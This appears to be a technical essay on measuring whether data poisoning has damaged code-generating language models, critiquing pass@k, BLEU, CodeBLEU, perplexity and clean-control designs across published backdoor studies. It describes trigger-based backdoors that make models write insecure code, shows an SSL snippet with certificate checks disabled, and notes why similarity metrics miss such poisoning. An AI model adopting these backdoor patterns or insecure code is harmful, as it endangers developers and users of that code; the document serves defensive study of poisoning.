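Suppose the chance of a correct program falls from 0.8 to 0.5 on every problem. Pass@1 falls by 30 points, which any of these tests would detect. Pass@10 only falls from 1 − 0.2¹⁰ to 1 − 0.5¹⁰, and both values are above 0.999. The damaged model writes 2.5 times as many faulty programs, but pass@10 barely changes because at least one program in ten is still almost always correct.

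Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k measures how often someone would succeed if they could generate *k* programs and already had the tests to pick out a correct one. Pass@1 better describes the situation of a developer who accepts the model's first suggestion.

For problems the model rarely solves, a larger *k* has the opposite effect. If the chance that one attempt succeeds falls from 2% to 0.5%, pass@1 drops by only 1.5 points, but pass@100 drops from about 87% to 39%. A tester who has generated 200 programs per problem can calculate both scores from the same data, so there is little reason to report only one.

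The two models also need the same sampling temperature, which controls how varied the programs are. Otherwise, the effect of a temperature change could look like an effect of training. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier, since this changes the behaviour being measured.

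### Why the comparison needs a clean control

Comparing a fine-tuned model's score with its base model's doesn't isolate the effect of poison, because fine-tuning changes scores whether or not the data is poisoned. For instance, Cognition's further training of Inkling-Small added more than 40 points on DeepSWE 1.1. If poison had reduced that gain by five points, the comparison would not have shown it.

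A base model might solve 100 of 164 problems, then 125 after fine-tuning on clean data, or 116 after fine-tuning on the same data with poison added. The poisoned model solves 16 more problems than the base model but nine fewer than the clean control, so a tester who compared it only with the base model would miss the loss. Training on a narrow set of clean examples may also weaken a model's general programming, and a tester with only the base model for comparison might wrongly blame poison.

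An experiment on a different kind of behaviour shows the same problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, training one version on correct answers and another on subtly harmful answers to the same questions. The unmodified model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the version trained on correct answers 78.6%, and the version trained on harmful ones 62.3%. The harmful answers therefore appear to lower the refusal rate by about 25 points when compared with the unmodified model, but by about 16 when compared with the control, the version trained on correct answers. The test used only 35 requests, so the drop from the unmodified model to the control could be chance, although other researchers have also found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

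Kaplan kept the questions, the number of examples and the amount of training the same in both versions. Doing the same for a code model means replacing each suspect program with a secure one for the same task, where possible. Deleting the suspect pairs would leave the control with less training and fewer examples of the task.

Even a good control also differs from the suspect model in its random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. When Kaplan repeated fine-tunes with new seeds, the results agreed within their margins of error. However, Wang found a benchmark on which models that differed only in their training seed showed significant differences more often than chance would explain. A paired test can establish that two particular models differ, but it can't separate the effect of poison from that of the seed.

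Training several controls addresses this, but it soon takes a lot of compute. If the poison had no effect on the score, the suspect model would be as likely as any control to come last, which with four controls is one time in five. A tester who relied on rank alone would need 19 controls to bring that down to 5%. Fewer are enough if the suspect model scores far below a tight cluster of controls, but the tester then has to assume something about how scores vary between seeds.

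### When the test finds no significant difference

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models that developers shrink to save computing costs and then describe as nearly unchanged. To support such a claim, the developer should state the largest acceptable difference in advance, then show that the true difference is smaller.

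The standard method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out a loss larger than the margin and a gain larger than the margin. In practice, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies inside the margin. The following table shows this check for three possible results on HumanEval, using the usual large-sample approximation for the intervals.

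| Problems lost | Problems gained | Change in score | Two-sided p-value | 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | −5.5 points | 0.035 | −9.3 to −1.7 |
| 30 | 21 | −5.5 points | 0.26 | −12.6 to +1.6 |
| 6 | 4 | −1.2 points | 0.75 | −4.4 to +1.9 |

Neither of the last two results is statistically significant, but the second puts a tighter limit on the possible loss. When the model loses 30 problems and gains 21, the true loss could be 12 points. When it loses 6 and gains 4, the tester can rule out a loss of more than 5 points but not a loss of 4.

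Statistics can't determine how wide the margin should be. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference and acknowledges that this choice was not made before the measurements. A 5-point margin on HumanEval allows a net loss of eight problems, which could easily include every problem that resembles the target pattern. A tester who picks the margin after seeing the interval can declare almost any pair of models equivalent.

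The conclusion also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan asked fine-tuned models whether they would accept more resources or influence than their task required. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, a model whose training answers were 75% harmful gave the desired response 1.2 points less often than the clean control (95% interval from 3.2 points less to 1.4 points more), which would satisfy a 5-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desired response 30 points less often than the control.

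## Comparing generated code with a reference solution

Pass@k requires programs that run, but many training examples for code models are fragments of two or three lines that do nothing on their own and have no tests. Researchers who work with such fragments often score a model's output by how closely it resembles a reference solution, an answer prepared in advance. This takes little effort and works on any piece of text, but a secure fragment and an insecure one may differ by only a couple of words.

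### Edit distance and BLEU

These three lines of Python prepare the settings for an encrypted connection:

```python
ctx = ssl.create_default_context()
ctx.check_hostname = True
ctx.verify_mode = ssl.CERT_REQUIRED
```

The second line makes the program check that the server's certificate belongs to the site it asked for. The third makes it reject a server that has no valid certificate. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, show that changing two words removes both checks:

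```python
ctx = ssl.create_default_context()
ctx.check_hostname = False
ctx.verify_mode = ssl.CERT_NONE
```

The effect is the same as that of `verify=False` in the earlier example.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. Turning `True` into `False` takes four edits, and turning `CERT_REQUIRED` into `CERT_NONE` takes seven. The reference has 96 characters, so the insecure version scores 1 − 11/96 ≈ 0.89.

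BLEU was designed in 2002 to score machine translation. It compares tokens, which in code are names, operators and punctuation marks. For each length *n*, let *p*ₙ be the share of the output's runs of *n* consecutive tokens that also occur in the reference. A repeated run counts only as often as the reference contains it. By default, NLTK, a widely used language-processing library, gives equal weight to runs of one to four tokens:

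BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4).

BP is the brevity penalty, which stops a model from getting a high score by outputting only a few tokens that are likely to match the reference. If the output has *c* tokens and the reference has *r*, BP is 1 when *c* is greater than *r* and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

The secure reference and the insecure version each have 19 tokens, so BLEU applies no brevity penalty. The insecure version matches the reference on 17 of 19 single tokens, 15 of 18 pairs, 13 of 17 runs of three and 11 of 16 runs of four, which gives a BLEU score of 0.79.

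A model might also write only the first line of the reference. This is secure, because `create_default_context` turns on both checks by default and the other two lines repeat its settings. Every run of tokens in the line matches the reference, but the line has only 7 tokens, so the brevity penalty reduces its score to e^(1 − 19/7) = 0.18. A model that wrote all three secure lines but called the variable `context` instead of `ctx` would score 0.63, so BLEU ranks the insecure program above both secure ones.

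The figures also depend on how the software splits the text. If it splits only at spaces, `ssl.CERT_REQUIRED` becomes one of nine tokens, and the insecure version's BLEU falls from 0.79 to 0.51. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both split the code the same way.

The change almost disappears over a whole test set because BLEU software usually adds up the matching runs over all programs before dividing. If a model exactly reproduced 99 other references of the same length and wrote the insecure version once, its BLEU would be 0.998.

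### What CodeBLEU adds

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, argued that BLEU ignores what makes code different from ordinary language, such as its small set of keywords and its strict structure. They defined a weighted sum of four scores:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df.

The second part matches single tokens but gives keywords five times the weight of other tokens. The third compares syntax trees, which show how a program's expressions are nested. The last compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return *y* but returns *x*. Its BLEU is 95.47 out of 100 and its syntax tree matches perfectly, but the data flow differs.

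The reference software, Microsoft's *my codebleu*, gives each part a weight of one quarter by default. We can apply its rules by hand to the SSL example, using the paper's formula for the keyword part.

Python treats `True` and `False` as keywords, so `False` has a weight of 5 in the insecure version. The other 18 tokens have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 23. The 17 matching tokens give a keyword-weighted score of 17/23, or 0.74.

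For the syntax part, Microsoft's code lists every subtree of the reference and counts how many also occur in the output. It compares node types and ignores names. The SSL reference has 13 subtrees, and the insecure version contains 10 of them, which gives a score of 0.77. The three missing subtrees are the second assignment, the statement around it and the whole program. They don't match because the parser has separate node types for `True` and `False`. Changing `CERT_REQUIRED` to `CERT_NONE` has no effect because both are names.

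In Microsoft's code, the data-flow part replaces all names with labels such as `var_0` and `var_1` before comparing. The two versions pass values between the same positions, so this part's score is a perfect 1. The average of the four parts is 0.82.

| Score against the secure reference | Checks switched off | Variable renamed | First line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the program secure? | No | Yes | Yes |
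| Edit-distance similarity | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| BLEU | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Keyword-weighted match | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Syntax-tree match | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Data-flow match | 1.00 | 1.00 | below 1 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.82 | 0.87 | below 0.50 |

CodeBLEU ranks the renamed program above the insecure one by only 0.05, and puts the shortest secure program far below both. The first line gets as much as 0.62 for syntax because the software can match the same subtree more than once, so the one expression `ssl.create_default_context` counts as a match for all four expressions of that form in the reference. No cut-off on any of these metrics would accept both secure programs and reject the insecure one.

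Other insecure changes are even harder to detect. Cotroneo and colleagues mention replacing `smtplib.SMTP_SSL()` with `smtplib.SMTP()`, which can send email unencrypted. Only a function name changes, so the syntax and data-flow parts, which CodeBLEU adds to BLEU, both give a full score. They also give a full score when an encryption key is shortened from 2048 to 1024 bits, because only a number changes.

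### How well similarity tracks correctness

A metric that overlooks security might still be a fair measure of whether a program works. Ren and colleagues had ten programmers rate a sample of outputs from 1 to 5 on three tasks: writing Java from descriptions, translating Java into C#, and repairing faulty Java. CodeBLEU agreed with their ratings better than BLEU or a count of exact copies of the reference did. But the programmers judged quality by reading the code, so a program that looked right could get a high rating without working.

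The paper's worked examples are less encouraging. One program lacks a closing brace and uses an undeclared variable, so it wouldn't compile and would fail every unit test, yet CodeBLEU gives it 69.73 out of 100. A correct program that differs from its reference only in the name of a variable scores 88.04.

BLEU can be a much worse measure of correctness. Suppose the reference is a function called `sum` that returns `second + first`. A function called `add` that returns `a + b` gives the same result but has a BLEU of only 0.10. If a model copies the reference but writes a minus sign instead of the plus, BLEU is 0.83. Chen and colleagues also found that incorrect programs from their model often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

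*Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance* proposes counting the changes needed to turn one syntax tree into another, and finds that this count correlates strongly with established metrics. The correlation is only weak support for the measure, because two similarity measures can correlate even if neither reliably indicates whether a program works.

Cotroneo and colleagues chose edit distance because earlier research, some of it their own, had found it among the metrics that correlate best with correctness for security-related Python. That is a reasonable basis for comparing a good model with a poor one. When some outputs are nonsense and others are nearly perfect, almost any similarity metric will correlate with correctness. But a poisoned model and its clean control both write mostly sensible code, and a correlation across the full range of quality doesn't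 show that the metric can detect a small difference between them.

### Seventy-two poisoned models scored by edit distance

Cotroneo and colleagues built a dataset of 823 descriptions, each paired with a short piece of Python code. Of the code samples, 568 were secure and 255 were insecure, and they wrote a secure equivalent for each insecure one. The weaknesses covered 24 CWE types, in the same three groups as Improta's later dataset.

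The researchers trained three models. CodeBERT and CodeT5+ had already been trained on large amounts of code, while Seq2Seq, a plain sequence-to-sequence network, was trained from scratch. All three are small and old by current standards, and the version of CodeT5+ has 220 million parameters. For each model and each of three groups of weaknesses, the researchers replaced between 5 and 40 secure training examples with their insecure equivalents, in steps of five, for a total of 72 experiments. Replacing 40 examples poisoned about 5.8% of the training set.

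The baseline models saw only secure examples, and the poisoned models received the same descriptions. Each baseline is therefore a clean control, which is a strength of the design.

Each of the 100 descriptions in the test set could lead a model to write insecure code, and about a third belonged to each group. Several of the researchers independently checked every output for weaknesses, because automatic tools couldn't analyse such short fragments. They found none in the output of the clean models. With 20 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 33% to 41% for CodeT5+, 12% to 33% for CodeBERT and 6% to 9% for Seq2Seq. These percentages fit 33 or 34 prompts per group, so 41% corresponds to 14 programs. With more poisoned examples, the rate reached about 81%.

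Edit-distance similarity changed very little in the two pre-trained models. The scores after poisoning are averages over all 24 experiments with each model.

| Model | Similarity before poisoning | Average after poisoning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 45.96% | 46.55% | 0.108 |
| CodeT5+ | 48.23% | 47.62% | 0.103 |
| Seq2Seq | 26.83% | 29.70% | below 0.0001 |

Cotroneo and colleagues concluded that the attack doesn't affect the correctness of code from pre-trained models and is therefore hard to detect. Their measurements don't support the claim about correctness, because they compared the text of the generated code with a reference solution and never ran the code. We therefore don't know whether the poisoned models would have passed as many unit tests as the clean ones.

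A non-significant p-value doesn't show that two scores are equal, but the p-values here can be used to estimate how large the difference could be. If the test used one average per experiment, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.1 to +1.3 points for CodeBERT and −1.4 to +0.1 for CodeT5+, so average similarity stayed nearly level.

The dose made little difference either. It accounted for 1.2% of the variation in similarity, while the choice of model accounted for 95%. These shares are hard to interpret alone, because Seq2Seq scores so far below the other models that any other effect looks tiny. The averages for the eight doses were typically about 0.9 points from the overall average.

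A successful attack might not have moved the score much more than this. With 20 poisoned examples, CodeBERT gave insecure answers to a third of the data-protection prompts, or 11 of the 100 test descriptions. If each of those answers lost as much similarity as the SSL example, which dropped by 11.5 points, the average for the whole test set would fall by only 1.3 points. Many of the insecure changes were smaller than the one in the SSL example.

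Seq2Seq's score rose by almost three points. The researchers attribute this to insecure fragments being shorter than secure ones, averaging 24 tokens compared with 31, and so easier for a weak model to generate. This is plausible, since the missing tokens are often the security checks. Seed variation may also have contributed, because the significance test treats the clean model's score as exact. A tester who looked only for a drop would have missed this rise, which was the only statistically significant change in the study.

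Similarity and attack success also had a moderate positive correlation of 0.44, probably because the pre-trained models were better at both reproducing the references and learning the poisoned pattern. A high similarity score is therefore not evidence that a model from an unknown source is safe.

Every test description contained a target pattern for one of the three groups, and none described a routine programming task unrelated to security. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether poisoning made the models worse at programming in general.

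### Which version was the reference?

The meaning of a change in similarity depends on whether the reference is secure. If a poisoned model writes the insecure SSL version and the reference is the secure one, the output's BLEU score is 0.79. If the reference is the insecure version, the same output scores a perfect 1, and a clean model that writes the secure version gets 0.79.

Cotroneo and colleagues describe their references only as the ground truth and don't say whether that code was secure. Successful poisoning should lower the score if the references were secure and raise it if they were insecure. If the test set contained both kinds, the two effects would partly cancel, and the average could stay level even if poisoning had changed many answers. CodeBERT's small rise and CodeT5+'s small fall are compatible with all three cases.

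Anyone using a similarity score to compare a suspect model with a clean control needs to know whether the references are the secure or the insecure versions of the code. Published datasets of insecure code often include both, so it is easy to load the wrong column. Running the security oracle on the references is a quick way to check.

### Scoring against both versions

If a tester has both a secure and an insecure reference for the same task, similarity becomes more informative. The tester can score each output *y* against both and take the difference:

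*d*(*y*) = similarity to the insecure version − similarity to the secure version.

With BLEU, *d* is +0.21 for an exact copy of the insecure SSL version and −0.21 for an exact copy of the secure one. The secure program with the renamed variable scores 0.63 against the secure reference and 0.51 against the insecure one, so *d* is −0.12. Renaming lowers both scores, but *d* is still negative, which correctly places the program closer to the secure reference.

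*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) made this kind of comparison for systems that look up relevant examples in a collection of code and add them to the model's prompt. The tampering was in that collection, so the models were not poisoned. Each of the 85 altered examples had a benign original, so every task had both an altered and a benign reference. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the average CodeBLEU of the output was 0.594 against the altered examples and 0.169 against the originals.

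This gap is good evidence that the model was following the altered examples, but it is surprisingly wide. The two SSL versions have a CodeBLEU of 0.82 against each other, so an output that resembled one would also resemble the other. The pairs printed in the paper also differ by only a few words. Many of the other pairs probably differ in ways unrelated to security, which would widen the gap. It would help here too to have a control that reports the same two scores for output the model wrote without seeing any altered examples.

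Gadey and colleagues used a separate language model, with rules for each weakness, to judge whether an attack had succeeded. They didn't use CodeBLEU for this, noting that high similarity doesn't prove the weakness is present. Their results support this. When they added security advice to the prompts, the outputs of Qwen 3.5 9B and Code Llama 13B had almost the same average similarity to the altered examples (0.498 and 0.499), but the judge found the weakness in 34 of Qwen's 85 programs and 60 of Code Llama's.

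The difference *d* also fails when a model reaches the same result by another route. Python has a function that creates connection settings with both checks already off:

```python
ctx = ssl._create_unverified_context()
```

This line is as insecure as the three-line version with `CERT_NONE`. Everything it shares with either reference comes from their first line, which is identical in both, so it scores the same against both and *d* is zero. The secure first line on its own also gives zero, for the same reason. Scoring against both versions can show that a model is reproducing a particular insecure fragment the tester already suspects, but it cannot give a vulnerability rate, because a model can write the same weakness in many other ways.

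## Studies in which poisoning left test scores level

Cotroneo and colleagues did not run the programs their poisoned models wrote, but four other research groups ran theirs. Each group fine-tuned open code models on tampered data, trained clean controls, and tested both on HumanEval. All four concluded that the poisoning did little or no harm to general programming ability. The scores mostly support this, although the weaker models solved so few problems that their scores could not have fallen far.

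### HumanEval scores beside a clean control

In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them (0.2%) poisoned. They tried three ways of preparing the poison for each of four weaknesses, which gave 12 poisoned models of each size. To measure attack success, they gave each model 40 files from real projects, each cut off just before a sensitive operation. An attack succeeded on a file if at least one of ten suggestions contained the exact insecure code the poison was meant to teach.

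Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, used the same family but more poison, usually 2% of the training data. They generated 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, which makes their scores much steadier.

In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) tested seven stronger models from the Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 families. They poisoned 162 of about 16,400 training pairs (1%) and generated ten programs per problem.

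The table gives the results for these three studies. The ranges cover the versions of the poison that have HumanEval scores, and the rows from Rubel and colleagues are for path traversal. Attack success is the share of files in the rows from Aghakhani and colleagues, and the share of all generated programs in the other rows.

| Study | Model | Poison | Attack success | Score | Clean control | Poisoned |
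|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | 0.2% | 17–37% | pass@50 | 17.7% | 14.6% (average) |
| | CodeGen 2.7B | 0.2% | 15–29% | pass@50 | 31.7% | 34.3–34.8% |
| Rubel and colleagues | CodeGen 350M | 2% | 64–66% | pass@1 | 5.5% | 5.2–5.3% |
| | CodeGen 2B | 2% | 37–77% | pass@1 | 9.2% | 8.8–8.9% |
| | CodeGen 6B | 2% | 67–73% | pass@1 | 11.6% | 11.9–12.0% |
| Hossen and colleagues | Code Llama 7B | 1% | 80–87% | pass@1 | 41.5% | 40.3–41.0% |
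| | Code Llama 13B | 1% | 77–81% | pass@1 | 47.4% | 45.7–46.0% |
| | Code Llama 34B | 1% | 82–83% | pass@1 | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 1% | 66–76% | pass@1 | 58.6% | 56.5–59.0% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 1% | 62–64% | pass@1 | 64.0% | 62.7–65.2% |
| | StarCoder2 7B | 1% | 66–85% | pass@1 | 44.1% | 45.4–47.2% |
| | StarCoder2 15B | 1% | 70–75% | pass@1 | 58.2% | 57.6–57.8% |

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the fourth study, used the 350M CodeGen model with a poisoning rate of 0.2%. It plots its HumanEval results as curves and reports that the poisoned models scored no worse than the clean control. When the trigger was present, up to 185 of 400 suggestions were insecure.

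### Small differences in both directions

The largest apparent loss in the table is in the 350M model of Aghakhani and colleagues, where pass@50 fell from 17.7% to 14.6%, or from 29 problems to 24. For a single pair of models, a loss of five problems cannot be significant, because the smallest loss that can be is six.

The poisoned score is an average over 12 models, which makes it steadier, but the clean score comes from a single control model. If poison had no effect, the control would still score highest among the 13 models one time in 13. The control's score also changed a lot during training. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), its pass@50 was 13.2%, below the poisoned average of 14.2%, and it pulled ahead only later. On pass@1, the poisoned average was still slightly higher after three epochs, at 5.3% against 4.5% for the control.

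Clean fine-tuning raised the 350M model's pass@50 by about three points from 14.6%, while poisoned fine-tuning added almost nothing. If the three-point gain is more than chance, the poison cancelled the benefit of the training. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that the poison did negligible harm because the poisoned models scored about as well as the model had before fine-tuning, but the right baseline is the model fine-tuned on clean data.

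The 2.7B results make that reading less likely, because the poisoned models scored about three points higher than the clean control. The researchers credit the larger model's capacity, which they say lets it learn the poison without losing its other skills. That could explain an unchanged score, but not why the poisoned models beat the control. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain both results.

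Rubel and colleagues also found that poisoned models sometimes scored higher than their controls and sometimes lower. All ten poisoned 350M models had a slightly lower pass@1 than the control, but nine had a higher pass@100. All four poisoned 6B models had a higher pass@1 than their control, by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

Rubel and colleagues attribute these differences to the random sampling of programs, but sampling cannot fully explain them. With 32,800 programs per model, the standard error from sampling for the difference between two 6B scores is at most about 0.25 points. The gain from 11.6% to 12.6% is four times that. The poisoned model was almost certainly better than the control on these 164 problems, probably because of luck in the training run. It had also trained on slightly more data, since the researchers left the poisoned files out of the control's training set without replacing them.

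Some of the level scores are also weak evidence, because the attack failed. The 6B model with the full-point gain gave the intended insecure code in only 12% of its completions, and two of the 350M models did so in 1%. A level score in such a model shows only that ineffective poison did not lower the score. The path traversal results are better evidence, because there the 6B model wrote insecure code 73% of the time with the trigger and 6% without it, while its HumanEval score stayed level.

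### How much the weaker models could lose

In Rubel and colleagues' study, the clean 350M model solved only about 25 of the 164 problems, even with 100 attempts at each. The other 139 or so could not reveal damage from poisoning, because a model can't get worse at a problem it never solves. For the 6B model, this was true of about 97 problems.

A low score also makes a proportional loss look small. The worst of the poisoned 350M models had a pass@1 of 5.1%, against 5.5% for the control. It lost only 0.4 points, but that is 7% of the control's score. If a model that solved 90% of the problems lost the same proportion, its score would fall by more than six points, and a tester would probably investigate. There is no good reason to think that damage scales this way, and the 6B models gained by similar proportions. But when scores are this low, small differences are not in themselves reassuring.

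The CodeGen results therefore rule out a collapse in programming ability, which some forms of tampering might cause. They are weak evidence that poisoning would change a capable model's score by no more than a point or two.

### Evidence from stronger models

Hossen and colleagues tested models that solved between 41% and 64% of the problems before poisoning, so their scores could have fallen much further. They report HumanEval scores for 17 triggerless poisoned versions, two or three of each model. These versions scored between 2.1 points lower and 3.1 points higher than their controls.

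Averaging each model's differences, and then averaging across the seven models, gives a loss of 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 0.7. This interval is much narrower than any single comparison in the study could provide, although it applies only to HumanEval's problems and to models like these seven. This average is the best evidence in these studies that successful poisoning can leave a functional score almost unchanged.

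The target pattern was requests about managing an operating system, such as handling files or processes. HumanEval has hardly any such tasks, and only about 1% of the poisoned models' HumanEval programs contained malicious code. The scores therefore show that the poison did not harm ordinary programming, but they don't measure whether the programs written for the target pattern still worked.

The poison also differed from the kind discussed so far because it trained the models to add openly malicious commands to a working program. Poisoned models more typically choose an insecure way of doing the task. This difference may affect the score, since learning to add commands could interfere less with a model's programming ability than learning to replace a correct function call with a worse one.

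For safety, the researchers commented out any malicious code they detected before running the tests. This hardly affected the triggerless models, because so few of their HumanEval programs contained malicious code. It affected backdoored models more when the researchers added the trigger to every problem. In one such test, the backdoored Code Llama 7B scored 32.9%, against 41.5% for the clean control. The researchers attribute the lower score to the commenting-out, which could break a program if the model had mixed malicious code with useful code. Without the trigger, three backdoored models scored 40.3%, 59.5% and 45.2%, all within 1.2 points of their controls.

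Hossen and colleagues also repeated an older attack that targeted Python programming problems in general, including all of HumanEval. Code Llama 7B then produced malicious code in 70% of its programs. With that code commented out, the model still scored 38.2%, which was only 3.3 points below the control. Anyone who read a handful of the programs would have noticed the problem, so it is worth keeping the programs from a benchmark run as well as the score.

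There is less evidence on newer models. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes poisoning a model through user feedback on its answers. The poisoned model turned off certificate checking with `verify=False` in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks, while its accuracy on TinyMMLU stayed at about 70%. But TinyMMLU is a short multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so this result is very weak evidence of whether the model's programs still worked.

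*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tunes much stronger models on insecure code: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models. It also trains a second copy of each on secure code with the same recipe, which is the right kind of control. All four insecure versions became less aligned in their answers to eight open-ended questions. These questions measure general behaviour rather than programming, but running unit tests on pairs like these would be a good way to extend the older results.

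I expect HumanEval to be a poor choice for such a test because it is too easy for current models. A model that solves a problem 99 times in 100 can lose some skill and still solve it nearly every time.

### Why perplexity barely moves

Three of the four groups also reported perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing text. The model reads a file token by token and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity is

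exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token | the tokens before it)).

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity requires only a collection of ordinary code, without tests or reference solutions.

Rubel and colleagues found that poisoning changed average perplexity by no more than 0.01 at any model size. For the 350M model, perplexity was 3.52 with and without poison, even when poisoned files made up 10% of the training data. Yan and colleagues reported perplexity between 2.80 and 2.90 for the clean control, depending on the epoch, and between 2.82 and 2.88 for the poisoned models.

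These results are less impressive than they look, because perplexity is an average over every token and very few tokens concern the target pattern. Suppose a clean model gives the secure function name a probability of 0.9 and a poisoned model gives it 0.01. The poisoned model's loss on that token is higher by log(0.9/0.01), or 4.5. If one token in 10,000 is affected, the average loss rises by 0.00045, and a perplexity of 3.52 becomes 3.522. For perplexity to rise by 0.01, about one token in 1,600 would have to be affected this much.

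Real target patterns can be much rarer. Aghakhani and colleagues searched roughly 230,000 Python files for the secure function involved in their path traversal attack and found it in 88. At that rate, their perplexity test set of 10,000 files would contain it in about four. A model could get all four wrong without visibly changing the average. If the poisoned behaviour depends on a trigger that the test files don't contain, the test may not detect it.

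Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to functional correctness. The clean 350M control of Aghakhani and colleagues had both its worst perplexity and its highest pass@50 after the third epoch, when its perplexity rose from 4.24 to 4.63. Eleven of the 12 poisoned models had a lower perplexity than the control at that point, so a tester who relied on this measure would have concluded that poisoning had improved the model.

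Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the insecure programs work. Yan and colleagues checked this for two weaknesses by reading the generated code, including 10,800 suggestions for the first. Of the suggestions that attempted the insecure code, between 85% and 98% were fully functional, depending on the version of the attack. Most of the others were cut off or contained a wrong name. This is more direct evidence than a HumanEval score because it concerns the programs that the poison changed.

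### Accuracy close to the target pattern

An earlier experiment measured both overall accuracy and accuracy near the target. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues studied systems that suggest the next name as a programmer types, such as `listdir` after `os.`. They trained OpenAI's GPT-2 and an older system called Pythia on code from 2,800 repositories. They ran no unit tests, and counted a prediction as correct if the model's top five suggestions included the name the programmer had chosen.

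The clean GPT-2 model was correct 92.7% of the time, and versions trained on poisoned data were correct 92.6% to 92.9% of the time. Pythia's accuracy was similarly level, at 88.5% for the clean model and 88.5% to 88.8% for the poisoned ones. Yet one poisoned GPT-2 model made an insecure encryption mode its first suggestion every time, while the clean model never did.

Overall accuracy fell slightly more when Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on poisoned data alone, though the drop was usually less than a point and at most two points. The larger drop makes sense because the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary code to help the model keep its other skills.

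They then tested the models on other names, none of them insecure, from the two Python modules the poison had targeted. After data poisoning, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 41% to 29% for the module that handles encrypted connections, and from 60% to 50% for the one that handles AES encryption. The poison had made the models worse at using each module as a whole, but this didn't show in the overall score because such code is rare. Only 2% of the training repositories, for example, contained code that chose an AES mode.

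In the models fine-tuned on the poison alone, accuracy on the AES module rose from 60% to almost 100%, partly because the test lines in that module had only one correct answer and the poison included examples of it. Accuracy on the connection module fell only from 37% to 34%. A tester would therefore have to look for both gains and losses in accuracy.

Rubel and colleagues suspect that their attacks had a similar local effect, making suggestions worse in code that relies heavily on the targeted modules. They did not measure this, and they could not have detected it with HumanEval because its problems rarely use web frameworks or encryption libraries.

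## Studies in which test scores fell, and what the fall shows

Two attack studies from 2026 report that poisoned models did worse than the originals on ordinary programming tasks. Neither study included a control model fine-tuned on clean data, so the fine-tuning itself, rather than the poisoned data, may have lowered the scores.

### One model poisoned five ways

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model, to make five poisoned versions. They trained each version to write code with a different weakness when triggered by a certain formatting style in the prompt's code.

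The table gives pass@1 for each version. Attack success is the share of programs generated from about 800 test prompts with the trigger that CodeQL flagged as insecure. CodeQL is a tool that analyses code without running it.

| Weakness | Attack success | HumanEval | Change | MBPP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 85.4% | – | 90.5% | – |
| CWE-20, unchecked input | 94.9% | 80.0% | −5.4 | 83.6% | −6.9 |
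| CWE-22, path traversal | 87.6% | 80.5% | −4.9 | 84.4% | −6.1 |
| CWE-78, command injection | 93.0% | 79.9% | −5.5 | 80.7% | −9.8 |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 82.9% | −2.5 | 83.9% | −6.6 |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 67.2% | 73.8% | −11.6 | 82.0% | −8.5 |

The abstract of *Poison with Style*, which the conference page repeats, uses the CWE-20 version as its example and reports "less than a 5% drop" on the two benchmarks. According to the table, that version lost 5.4 points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP, or 6.3% and 7.6% of the original scores, so the abstract understates the loss. The introduction puts the loss at less than 6%, and the discussion of the table gives an average of 5.4%, but the ten falls average 6.8 points.

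Each model wrote one program per HumanEval problem. The original solved 140 of the 164 problems, and the SQL injection version solved 121, a drop too large to be due to chance. The other four versions each solved between 4 and 9 fewer problems than the original, and any one of these drops could be due to chance. Tran and colleagues don't publish results for individual problems, so a paired test isn't possible.

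MBPP gives clearer evidence because it is larger. The scores are consistent with a test set of 378 problems, the size of the EvalPlus version. At that size, even the smallest fall, 23 problems, is significant in an unpaired test (p ≈ 0.01), so the models almost certainly got worse at these problems.

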